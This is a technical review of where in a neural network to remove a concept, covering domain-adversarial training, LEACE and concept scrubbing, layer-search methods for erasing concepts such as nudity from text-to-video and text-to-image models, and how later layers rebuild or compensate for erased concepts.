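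In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) adapted AlexNet to recognise office objects in pictures from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. They added a narrow layer after the second of its two 4,096-unit layers, then penalised the squared distance between the average representations of two of the sources at the new layer. They expected the narrow layer to keep the classifier from overfitting to details of the source it learned from.

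They chose both the position and the width by measurement. They placed the added layer after the one where the two sources were already closest. They then trained networks with added layers of 64 to 4,096 numbers and kept the width that brought the sources closest together, which was 256. Another width was more accurate, but accuracy was lower at both extremes. The network learned from shop pictures, without any labels for the webcam pictures, and classified 59.4 per cent of the webcam pictures correctly, compared with 52.2 per cent for the best earlier method.

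*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) attached an adversary to the same layer of 256 numbers. Under a different test procedure, accuracy when transferring from shop images to webcam images rose from 64.2 per cent without adaptation to 73.0 per cent with it.

The step from 4,096 to 256 numbers is a 16-fold contraction, more than three times as severe as M7's. Removing a concept after a strong contraction therefore need not harm the task. The reason may be that the same 31 kinds of object appear in every source, so nothing ties the source to the label, whereas the stripes in the training digits depend on the label. This fits the idea that removing a concept at a narrow layer harms the task mainly when training has already linked the two.

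Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) compared layers directly in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They removed gender from ResNet-50 at three points: the image, the fourth convolutional block, and the fifth and last block. The tasks were recognising objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and recognising actions in the imSitu collection.

To measure what remained, they trained one classifier to guess gender from the network's answers and another to guess it from the true labels, with enough random errors added to the labels to match the network's performance. The difference in accuracy, which they call bias amplification, shows how much more accurately gender can be guessed from the network's answers than from the altered labels. F1 measures task performance, and higher is better.

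| Adversary attached to | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Image | 8.0 | 52.8 | 15.5 | 36.9 |
| Fourth block | 6.5 | 51.1 | 16.2 | 38.4 |
| Fifth block | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |

The fifth block gave the best trade-off, although its output is only half as wide as the fourth's. This is evidence against preferring a layer simply because it is earlier or wider. It is still consistent with penalising a concept before the network contracts, because both outputs precede a contraction. The adversaries also had different designs, so their position may not be the only reason for the difference.

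In speech recognition, placement hardly affected the error rate. Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018), in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, attached a speaker-identification branch after the 2nd, 8th or 15th of 17 layers and trained the network either to hide the speaker's identity or to reveal it. With the transcribed training data alone, word error rates on the test set were between 5.6 and 5.9 per cent for every position and both aims, compared with 5.9 per cent without the branch. The ordinary network already lost information about the speaker in its later layers, so there may have been little left for the adversary to improve.

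In *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks*, Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues (2016) trained a network to outline brain injuries in scans and an adversary to identify which of two scanners had made each image. They used the Dice score, which is 100 when the network's outline matches an expert's exactly. Attaching the adversary to layer 2, 4, 8 or 10 alone gave scores between 61.0 and 61.3, while attaching it to layers 4, 6, 8 and 10 together gave 62.7. A network without adaptation that used only the types of scan common to both scanners scored 59.7. Scores varied by about 20 points between patients, so the advantage of using several layers is small.

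Their reasons for using several layers do not involve width. If removal at an early layer is incomplete, later layers can recover the concept from what remains. If removal happens only late, the early layers may already have used capacity on features that the network then has to discard. The same reasoning could explain why M7 did best when the penalty covered both an early layer and the last one.

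Others had also treated several layers before 2023. *Label Efficient Learning of Transferable Representations across Domains and Tasks* (2017) connected one adversary to many layers and reported better accuracy and more stable training. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) gave each layer its own adversary. In medical imaging, *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency* (2022) found no consensus on where to attach an adversary and tried both earlier and later layers. Klochkov and colleagues added a way to choose the layers from the network's shape, along with their new penalty.

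### How far to trust the rule

The argument that contraction is the cause starts from M7, which has the strongest contraction of the three networks. But M7 also has the fewest layers, the largest filters and the narrowest last layer. Each number in its last layer depends on a 25 by 25 patch of the image, compared with 21 by 21 in M3 and M5. Any of these differences could make its last layer harder to treat.

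A better experiment would change only the number of channels in the last layer. With 900 channels instead of 192, M7's last layer would have 14,400 numbers, the same as the layer before it. With 48 channels instead of 160, M5's last layer would have 3,072, the same as M7's has now. If contraction is the cause, a penalty on the last layer alone should work in the altered M7 and fail in the altered M5. Because width also affects the size of the penalty, the experiment should try several penalty strengths for each network.

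No independent replication seems to exist. Delzer and Bender compared several recent methods for correcting spurious correlations, but not this one. For methods that project out a concept, they call the choice of layer crucial and warn that finding the best one may take extensive tuning. They also found such tuning unreliable when the validation data contain few examples from the smallest groups. A reliable rule based only on the network's shape would avoid this tuning and the need for those examples.

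For now, the rule is a reasonable way to pick a few candidate layers in a convolutional network. The evidence better supports penalising the concept in an early wide layer together with the last layer than in every layer before a contraction. Klochkov and colleagues report that the method is slow to train and scales poorly to large models, and they left vision transformers and language models for future work.

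Casademunt and colleagues introduced a related method for transformers, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the method as deleting labelled concept directions from the residual stream while a model is being fine-tuned. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. It has the same width at every layer, so a rule based on contraction cannot determine where to remove a concept.

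## Choosing a layer by measurement when width does not vary

Width is the same at every layer in most transformers, so choosing a layer requires some other measurement. The compute needed ranges from one pass of some labelled examples through the network to repeating the whole removal at every layer.

### How accurately a probe detects the concept

The simplest approach is to fit a linear probe for the concept at each layer and compare the probes' accuracy. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, did this for nudity in the text encoder of Wan2.2-5B, a model that generates video from a written prompt. The encoder has 24 layers of equal width. Their concept datasets pair prompts that differ only in the concept. For parachutes, one prompt describes a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert, and the other omits the parachute.

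At layers 0 to 8, the probes misclassified between 4.1 and 4.5 per cent of the nudity prompts. The error then fell steadily, to 0.4 per cent at layers 20 and 21. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the later layers separate nudity from other content more clearly.

That is a tenfold drop in error, but even the worst probe was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Probe accuracy also measures only how well a layer separates the concept. A layer might separate nude from clothed figures perfectly along a direction that it also uses for human bodies in general, and deleting that direction would damage the output for every prompt about people. Probe accuracy can rule out layers where the concept is barely detectable, but it is a poor way to rank the rest.

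### The angle between concept and task

A second probe, fitted to the task label, makes it possible to estimate overlap. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, defines the entanglement of a task and a shortcut at a given layer as

|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖),

where w_c and w_s are the weights of the task probe and the shortcut probe. This is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the probes are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line.

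Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, to classify sentences as positive or negative. Some training sentences contained a shortcut, with capital letters marking negative sentences and lower case marking positive ones. Llama classified 93.2 per cent of clean test sentences correctly when no training sentences contained the shortcut, but only 49.0 per cent, no better than guessing, when 99 per cent of them did. Gemma fell from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. These losses came from learning a shortcut, not from removing a concept. They also varied with the set-up, as Llama scored 69.6 per cent in separate runs with the same share of shortcut sentences but 10,000 training sentences instead of 2,000.

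During the 99 per cent runs, entanglement in the deeper layers was about 0.25 to 0.28 in Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 in Gemma. For two random directions in a layer of 2,000 numbers, it would average about 0.02. When the shortcut was instead the words "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" before each sentence, a probe could detect it almost perfectly, but entanglement was lower. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when it lines up with the task, not merely when it is detectable.

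The speaker labels are a warning against relying on probe accuracy, but they are also evidence against relying on the angle, because shortcuts with similar angles did quite different amounts of harm. In Llama, the entanglement of the speaker labels was roughly 0.1 to 0.15, about the same as that of a third shortcut, the number of words that two sentences share in a test of logical inference. But accuracy with the speaker labels was 30 points higher when the shortcut was present than when it was absent, while the gap for shared words was 15 points.

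At these values, projecting out the shortcut would also remove only a modest part of the task direction. With a cosine of 0.34, or an angle of 70 degrees, it would remove 12 per cent of the task direction's squared length.

The angle between two probes may also differ from the angle between the directions the layer uses. Suppose the task signal and the shortcut are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, along directions 60 degrees apart. With almost no noise, a probe fitted by least squares cancels out the other signal, so the two probes are 120 degrees apart and their cosine is −0.5. With a great deal of noise, the probes line up with the two directions and the cosine is +0.5. At a noise variance of 0.87 in every direction, the cosine is zero and the concepts look perfectly separate. The difference of averages, computed for each concept on balanced examples, gives 60 degrees at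 every noise level if there are enough examples, so it is a safer basis for comparing layers.

### Trial removals

A more direct test is to remove the concept at each layer in turn and see what changes. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* applied LEACE in BERT to negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The table shows how much each removal reduced the distance between representations of matched sentences that differ in the concept.

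| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment | 2.6% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Entailment | 0.1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

Random edits of the same size changed the distances by at most 0.7 per cent on average, so most of the effects in the table are specific to the concept. The exception is entailment at layer 3, where LEACE had almost no effect. Among these four layers, the effect was greatest at layer 11 for negation and at layer 9 for the other two concepts.

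These figures measure how much of the concept the edit removed, but not how the edit affected task performance. In a separate test of inference with negation, erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent, although the same edit had reduced distances by only 3 per cent. Erasing negation at deeper layers slightly improved accuracy on average, apparently because it removed a misleading similarity between sentences. The study presents its erasure results only as supporting evidence, and the starting accuracy of 59 per cent is low. Still, the results show that an edit can affect the concept most at one layer and a task most at another. A trial removal should therefore also measure task performance, and compare the loss with that from a random edit at the same layer.

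### Letting training choose the layer

LEACE is a formula, so trying it at every layer takes little compute, but other methods have to train something for each trial. Xie and colleagues estimate that a full sweep of their encoder would take 24 times as much compute as a single run. Their method, CLEAR, learns which layer to edit within one run, which takes about two hours on one GPU.

CLEAR gives each layer k a preference αₖ, and all the preferences start out equal. At each step of training, it converts them into shares that add up to one:

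pₖ = exp((log αₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The random numbers gₖ make the search try different layers. The temperature τ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, so the shares are spread out at first and end up almost entirely on one layer. Because the shares change smoothly with the preferences, ordinary gradient training can optimize the choice between separate layers.

Meanwhile, a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features learns to reconstruct the representations, with most weight on the layers that currently have large shares. One autoencoder can serve every layer because the layers all have the same width.

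CLEAR then estimates how specific each feature is to the concept. It measures the feature's activity on prompts without the concept and divides this by the activity of the most active feature on those prompts. The result is the feature's shared weight, and one minus the shared weight is its specific weight. Adding up the features' activity with each set of weights gives two totals, S_shared and S_specific. The search adjusts the preferences to reduce

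log(1 + S_shared / S_specific) + reconstruction error.

The first term is small at layers where most of the activity comes from features specific to the concept. CLEAR alternates between improving the autoencoder and updating the preferences.

CLEAR keeps only the layer with the highest preference, because editing the top two gave worse results. Whenever the model runs, CLEAR multiplies each feature's activity by its specific weight, converts the result back into a representation and subtracts γ times that amount. γ is usually 10, so the subtraction pushes the representation well past the point where the concept's estimated contribution is removed.

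Across ten kinds of object, the whole method reduced the share of video frames showing the target from 61.8 to 12.8 per cent on average, compared with 24.5 per cent for the best competing method. The methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the choice of layer. A sweep in which Xie and colleagues removed nudity at every second layer is more informative. Higher consistency in the table means that the video matches the prompt better. The table also includes the probe errors from their earlier test.

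| Layer edited | Probe error | Frames with nudity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% | 23.12 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.2% | 8.12 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 7.12 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.22 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 11.2% | 9.61 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 4.97 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 10.97 |
| 14 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.38 |
| 16 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 9.96 |
| 18 | 0.5% | 32.9% | 19.31 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 13.4% | 16.45 |
| 22 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 18.48 |

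Edits up to layer 16 suppressed nudity strongly but cut consistency with the prompts by more than half. With edits from layer 18 onwards, the videos matched their prompts much better, but more of them showed nudity. Some loss of consistency is unavoidable, since the prompts asked for nudity.

Probe error would not have predicted this pattern. It fell from 4.4 to 0.6 per cent between layers 8 and 16, while consistency hardly changed. Layer 6 had one of the worst probes, but an edit there suppressed nudity far better than one at any of the last three layers tested.

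The sweep may also mix the effect of the layer with the effect of the edit's strength. In another test, at layer 18, raising γ from 10 to 12 reduced nudity from 11.1 to 3.2 per cent and consistency from 17.54 to 9.33. The result at γ = 12 is close to the one for layer 16 in the table. The early layers may look destructive partly because the same γ makes a stronger edit there. It would be fairer to adjust γ at each layer until nudity fell to the same level, and then compare consistency.

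The specific weights could add to the damage at any layer. A background feature one tenth as active as the most active one gets a specific weight of 0.9, so CLEAR subtracts it almost as strongly as a feature that only the concept activates.

The paper's figures for layer 18 are also inconsistent. Nudity appears in 32.9 per cent of frames in the sweep, 11.1 per cent in the main comparison and 10.9 per cent in a comparison of search methods. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a weaker edit in the sweep could account for it, since γ = 8 gave 28.4 per cent and a consistency of 19.43. A discrepancy this large at a single layer makes the exact ranking of layers unreliable.

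### Does the best layer depend on the concept?

To test the search, Xie and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One tried every fourth layer and kept the layer that suppressed the concept most. The other ran the same search using only reconstruction error. Each cell gives the chosen layer and the share of frames that still showed the concept.

| Concept | Unedited | Best of every fourth layer | Search by reconstruction only | Full search |
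|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer spaniel | 23.6% | Layer 12: 0.0% | Layer 15: 14.0% | Layer 2: 4.8% |
| Parachute | 89.6% | Layer 8: 15.8% | Layer 13: 27.0% | Layer 6: 18.4% |
| Nudity | 67.3% | Layer 16: 4.2% | Layer 14: 9.4% | Layer 18: 10.9% |

Choosing by reconstruction alone led to layers 13 to 15 for all three concepts. These were clearly worse choices for spaniels and parachutes, which is unsurprising because a layer can be easy to reconstruct without separating the concept from anything else. For nudity, however, reconstruction alone gave slightly stronger suppression than the full search. Image quality was lower, but the aesthetics score was higher.

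The other two approaches gave different layers for different concepts, but their results also differed from each other. For spaniels, one gave layer 12 and the other layer 2, with similar image quality. Several layers may therefore work about equally well for a concept, even if no single layer suits every concept.

The type of concept is not a reliable guide to which layer to use, so a new concept needs its own measurements. Xie and colleagues suggest that shallow layers suit ordinary objects and deeper ones suit complex, sensitive concepts, but their search selected layer 18 for cassette players and chainsaws as well as for nudity.

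### Setting the target at one layer and training another

Training can change the weights of one layer to achieve a removal defined at another. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) does this in CLIP's text encoder, which the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. Earlier researchers had traced visual attributes to the first layer of this encoder and developed Diff-QuickFix, which removes concepts by editing that layer.

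Lee and colleagues first tried a more forceful version, training the first layer to move its output for nudity prompts towards random vectors. On a set of risky prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 24.81 to 0.75 per cent. But images for ordinary captions no longer matched the captions well, and a standard score for this match fell from 0.310 to 0.187.

Their final method, HiRM, still trains only the first layer but sets the target at the last one. It minimises the average, over the tokens t in the prompt, of

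‖hₜ − c rₜ‖²,

where hₜ is the last layer's output for that token, rₜ is a random vector of length one and c sets its size. The layers in between stay frozen, and the training signal passes back through them to the first layer. On a larger set of risky prompts, nudity fell from 17.80 to 0.96 per cent. The match with ordinary captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.304.

Lee and colleagues tried each of the first three and last three layers as the target, always training the first layer. Early targets removed the concept more strongly but did substantially more damage to other images, and the last layer gave the best balance. This resembles the trade-off in CLEAR's sweep, which used a different encoder and method. Lee and colleagues explain their result by saying that early layers represent partial features that many concepts share, and only later layers combine them into a complete meaning.

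The advantage of a late target was much smaller for simpler concepts. Diff-QuickFix removed an artistic style from 96.4 per cent of images and left other styles recognisable in 93.9 per cent. The better version of HiRM, which aims at a broader concept such as "painting" instead of random vectors, scored 96.2 and 92.7 per cent.

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) locates and edits the concept in a single layer, chosen by its attention weights, which set how much each word's representation draws on the others. A layer's score is the average attention between a sensitive adjective and the noun it describes, minus the amount by which the adjective changes attention elsewhere in the prompt. Scoring the layers requires no training, so it takes about as little compute as fitting probes.

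In Stable Diffusion 1.4, layer 10 had the highest score. An edit there reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in the test images from 646 to 5. The same method left 17 at layer 9, which had nearly the same score, and 24 at layer 3, where the score first peaked. All three edits eliminated more than 96 per cent of detections. The study does not report image quality by layer, so the edit at layer 3 might have done much more damage to other content.

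The edit itself made a larger difference. OrthoEraser uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features most specific to nudity and temporarily subtracts them. It then runs the autoencoder again to see which other features have shifted. The final edit removes only the part of the nudity direction that is perpendicular to the features that shifted most. With this protection, images from the edited model differed from the original model's by 1.15 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 16.64 when the method suppressed the nudity features directly.

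The size of those shifts would also be a natural way to compare layers, because it estimates, without generating images, how much removing a concept disturbs other features. Shi, Wu and colleagues measure it only after choosing the layer. Using it to choose the layer would require an autoencoder for each candidate, or a shared one like CLEAR's.

### Removing a concept while fine-tuning a language model

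In concept ablation fine-tuning, the layers keep changing, so a measurement taken beforehand may go out of date. None of the studies discussed here compares layers for this kind of fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from Singh, who added a penalty on entanglement at the last layer only. The penalty discourages correlation between the amounts of the task and shortcut directions in each representation. After the first 50 training steps, the method refits the two probes every ten steps to keep up with the model. The table shows accuracy on test data without the shortcut, after training with 99 per cent shortcuts.

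| Shortcut | Model | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker labels | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker labels | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be very unlikely in separate training runs. The paper also labels its curves for other random seeds "illustrative". These results need replication before anyone relies on them. Singh measured entanglement at every layer but applied the penalty only at the last, so the study cannot show that the last layer is best.

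Another reason to include a late layer is that fine-tuning tends to change representations more towards the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* found this pattern in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs. It measured the change at seven depths, and the last accounted for 41 per cent of the total in BERT, 47 per cent in the language model Pythia and 98 per cent in GPT-2. A shortcut that a model learns during fine-tuning is therefore likely to show up in the late layers.

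This pattern arises partly because layers near the output usually receive larger weight updates. When the study made the updates proportionally equal at every layer, the upward trend disappeared in a small Pythia model trained to predict the next word, but persisted in BERT and GPT-2 on their usual training tasks. The study also tested whether the layers that change most are the best places for adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a frozen model. In Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, placing adapters in those layers beat random placement in five of six comparisons. In BERT, it helped with only one of three training tasks. The amount a layer's representations change is therefore at best a rough guide to where to intervene.

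Someone fine-tuning a model has no direct comparison to follow, but they can start with the measurements that take little compute. The difference of averages at each layer, computed on balanced examples, shows where the concept is detectable and how much it overlaps with the task. They can then pick a few candidate layers at different depths, including a late one, and do a short fine-tuning run for each with the removal switched on at that layer. The removal strength should be set separately for each layer so that every run suppresses the concept equally, and the directions need refitting as the model changes. The best layer is the one whose run gives the highest accuracy on examples where the shortcut no longer works.

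## One layer or several

Removing a concept at one layer may not be enough, even if the layer is well chosen, because later layers can compute the concept again. Removing it at more layers prevents some of this, but each extra edit can also reduce performance on the task.

### How later layers rebuild a concept

Linear erasure can leave a trace that a later layer turns back into a clear signal. Suppose a layer stores stripes in two numbers. The first, a, is +1 for striped images and −1 for others. The second, t, shows whether the stripes are lighter or darker than their background. It is +2 or −2, equally often, for striped images and 0 for the rest. LEACE, fitted on a balanced concept dataset, sets a to zero but doesn't change t, because t averages zero with or without stripes. The next layer can then compute

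|t| − 1,

which equals the original a for every image. This takes only two units that replace negative numbers with zero, one for t and one for −t.

Later layers can also reconstruct the concept from correlated features. A language model that has lost its gender direction at one layer may still represent names, pronouns and professions there, which often indicate gender.

Information can also bypass the edit through a residual network's shortcuts or through attention between a transformer's tokens. If an edit covers only some tokens, later layers can recover the concept from the unedited ones.

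### Probing the layers after an edit

Elazar and colleagues looked for this kind of recovery in their amnesic probing study. They removed part-of-speech information from BERT's representations at one layer, ran the rest of the network on the edited representations, and fitted new probes at every later layer. When the input words were not masked, later layers recovered much of the information. The later probes were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than in the unedited network after removal at one of the first seven layers, but 16.6 to 46.4 points less accurate after removal at a deeper layer.

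The pattern reversed when BERT had to guess a hidden word from its neighbours. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers scored 32.7 to 42.1 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for always guessing the most common part of speech. Elazar and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that a visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers can recover it from other information about the word. For a hidden word, only the context is available, and an early edit may interrupt the inference. The edit also skipped the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so some information may have bypassed it through those tokens.

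A concept erased at one layer can return almost immediately. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied AION-1, a transformer with 12 blocks that helps to estimate galaxies' redshifts, a proxy for their distances. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of block 1. Before the edit, a linear probe explained 90.3 per cent of the variation in extent there, and afterwards it explained none. But after the attention step of block 2, a new probe explained 90.9 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent in the unedited model.

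This is likely because erasure was tested on the average over all tokens. Most of AION-1's tokens describe small patches of the image, and attention can still combine them to recover the galaxy's size from how light is spread across the patches.

The edit still reduced performance on the task. At the end of the encoder, the share of variation in redshift that a linear probe could explain fell from 91.8 to 86.5 per cent. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extent information in later layers is not a complete substitute for what they erased. Editing a single layer can therefore reduce task performance without permanently removing the concept.

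Recovery also affects how to interpret comparisons between layers. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing with its own eraser, removing part-of-speech information had only mild effects on BERT's word predictions until layer 8, and the largest effect was at layer 11. The paper concludes that the concept's influence is concentrated there. But early removal may also look harmless because many later layers can rebuild the concept, while only one layer follows layer 11. The results for visible words support this explanation.

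The result also depends on the removal method. In the same experiment, repeated projection had its largest effect at layer 6, but it deleted so many directions that the damage may have had little to do with parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that LEACE and projection along the difference of averages passed control tests for this problem, while repeated projection did not.

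Not every network recovers from an early intervention. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped right after the change and recovered in later layers, but in TabPFN, one of these models, it typically did not recover from changes to early layers. These experiments disrupted whole layers instead of removing one concept, but their results are a reason to test for recovery in each network.

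### Compensation without recovery

A model's output can also survive an edit when no later layer has rebuilt the concept. Researchers call this self-repair when they switch off one component of a language model and later components seem to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this compensation is already present in the intact model.

They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to a full reversal (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution E depended reliably on λ, roughly along a straight line:

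E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when λ is zero. The slope γ was negative for 52 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise, which is not what they found.

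*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a related pattern in ordinary use, where layers correct earlier layers several times on nearly every token. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Other heads acted as backups, contributing more with each removal, and the suppression that normally opposes retrieval fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct links from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this backup response, so an edit to one link may miss most of what later layers do.

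These experiments switched off neurons and attention heads, and concept directions may behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a small change in the output is weak evidence of recovery. The concept may have returned, a component that was counteracting its effect may have become less active, or the model may never have used the concept. A probe at the later layers can detect whether the concept has returned.

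### Concept scrubbing

*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in order:

1. Run labelled examples up to the first layer's input.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these representations and apply it.
3. Run the layer on the edited representations.
4. Fit a new eraser to the result, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

If Hₗ is the input to layer l, rₗ the eraser fitted to it and fₗ the layer's computation, then

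Hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(rₗ(Hₗ)).

It would be simpler to fit every eraser on the unedited network and switch them all on together. This can fail because each edit changes what the later layers compute. In the stripes example, suppose the next layer outputs two numbers:

a and |t| − 1 − a.

In the unedited network, the second number is always zero, so a later-layer eraser fitted on that network removes only the first number. But once an eraser at the earlier layer sets a to zero, the second number becomes |t| − 1, which encodes the stripes perfectly, and the later eraser does not remove it. The term −a works like one of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights. A later eraser fitted after the first edit would remove the concept from the second number.

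Fitting in sequence takes more memory or compute. The researchers stored the representations of every example between layers, which took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them from the start at each layer avoids this storage, but the total compute grows with the square of the number of layers.

They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. The table shows the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random control deleted the same number of directions. SAL, a competing method, also achieves linear erasure but doesn't adjust for correlations between the numbers in a representation. The last column shows the error from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

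| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

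The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech. It also attributes SAL's larger errors to damage to information other than part of speech, so a study using SAL alone would have overestimated that reliance.

LEACE may overestimate it too. In three of the four Pythia models, the error after LEACE was higher than the error from predicting with frequencies alone. A model that had adapted to losing parts of speech could always predict from frequencies, so some of the error must come from frozen layers mishandling unfamiliar inputs. The random control may miss part of this damage because, for each batch of text, it deleted the same random directions at every layer, while LEACE fitted new directions at each layer.

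Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, and the erasers edited that copy rather than the stream itself. The stream could therefore carry the concept past every edit to any block without an eraser, so every block that should not use the concept needs one.

### How the cost grows with each layer

The number of directions deleted per layer matters far more when the edit covers many layers. By the earlier estimate, deleting k random directions from a layer of 768 numbers removes k/768 of an unrelated feature's squared length on average. If an edit deletes k new random directions at each of 12 layers, and the layers otherwise pass the feature on unchanged, the share that survives is

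(1 − k/768)¹².

| Directions deleted per layer | Lost after one layer | Lost after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 17 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 36 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 360 | 47% | 99.95% |

The rows for 17 and 360 match LEACE and repeated projection on parts of speech. Repeated projection deleted 36 directions to remove the starts of phrases.

The estimate overstates the damage to the task if the layers share directions, because deleting a direction a second time changes nothing unless a layer in between has written to it. Real networks probably fall between these extremes.

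Elazar and colleagues' random controls suggest how much loss a network can tolerate. Deleting 133 random directions from BERT's last layer lowered word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0 to 92.6 per cent. Deleting 585 lowered it to 56.5 per cent, and 738 to 12.3 per cent. Judging roughly from these figures, BERT could tolerate the loss from 17 directions at each of 12 layers, but not from 360. This agrees with *LEACE*, which reports that transformers' output collapses into gibberish after repeated projection at several layers.

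Edits that add a change to the representation accumulate differently from projections. If edits 1 to N change an unrelated representation by d₁ to d_N, the squared size of the total change is

‖d₁ + … + d_N‖² = Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ.

Twelve changes of equal size add up to about 3.5 times the size of a single change if they are all perpendicular to each other, and 12 times if they all point the same way.

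In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect for concepts removed one after another from the same weights. Their method, CEASE, keeps new edits away from the main directions of earlier ones and protects the generic replacement that all the edits share, such as "a person" for a celebrity. They erased 100 celebrities in turn from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the model on 100 others. Recognition of those others fell from 70.6 per cent to zero with UCE, but only to 65.9 per cent with CEASE. The arithmetic also applies to edits at several layers of a residual stream, although the layers in between may enlarge or shrink each change.

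### Why a second layer helped in one study and hurt in another

In M7, penalising two layers during training worked much better than penalising the last layer alone. Xie and colleagues found the opposite with CLEAR when they edited the two layers that its search ranked highest for nudity. The table shows their results for different strengths of the second edit, with the first fixed at 10.

| Strength at second layer | Frames with nudity | Consistency with prompt |
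|---|---|---|
| No second edit | 11.1% | 17.54 |
| 6 | 20.7% | 14.24 |
| 8 | 22.5% | 13.89 |
| 10 | 30.1% | 14.66 |
| 12 | 16.8% | 13.25 |
| 14 | 13.9% | 13.13 |

Every two-layer edit left more nudity and matched the prompt less well than the single-layer edit. Xie and colleagues conclude that the edits interfere with each other.

Excessive strength alone doesn't explain this. If it did, the weakest second edit should have come closest to the single-layer result, but the strongest one left the least nudity.

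A poor fit at the second layer is more plausible. During the search, CLEAR's shared autoencoder specialises in the winning layer, which ends up with over 90 per cent of the weight, while the runner-up gets less than 5 per cent. The autoencoder may therefore represent the second layer poorly and subtract the wrong features. CLEAR also learns its features from the unedited model, although the earlier edit changes the input to the later one. Concept scrubbing avoids this problem.

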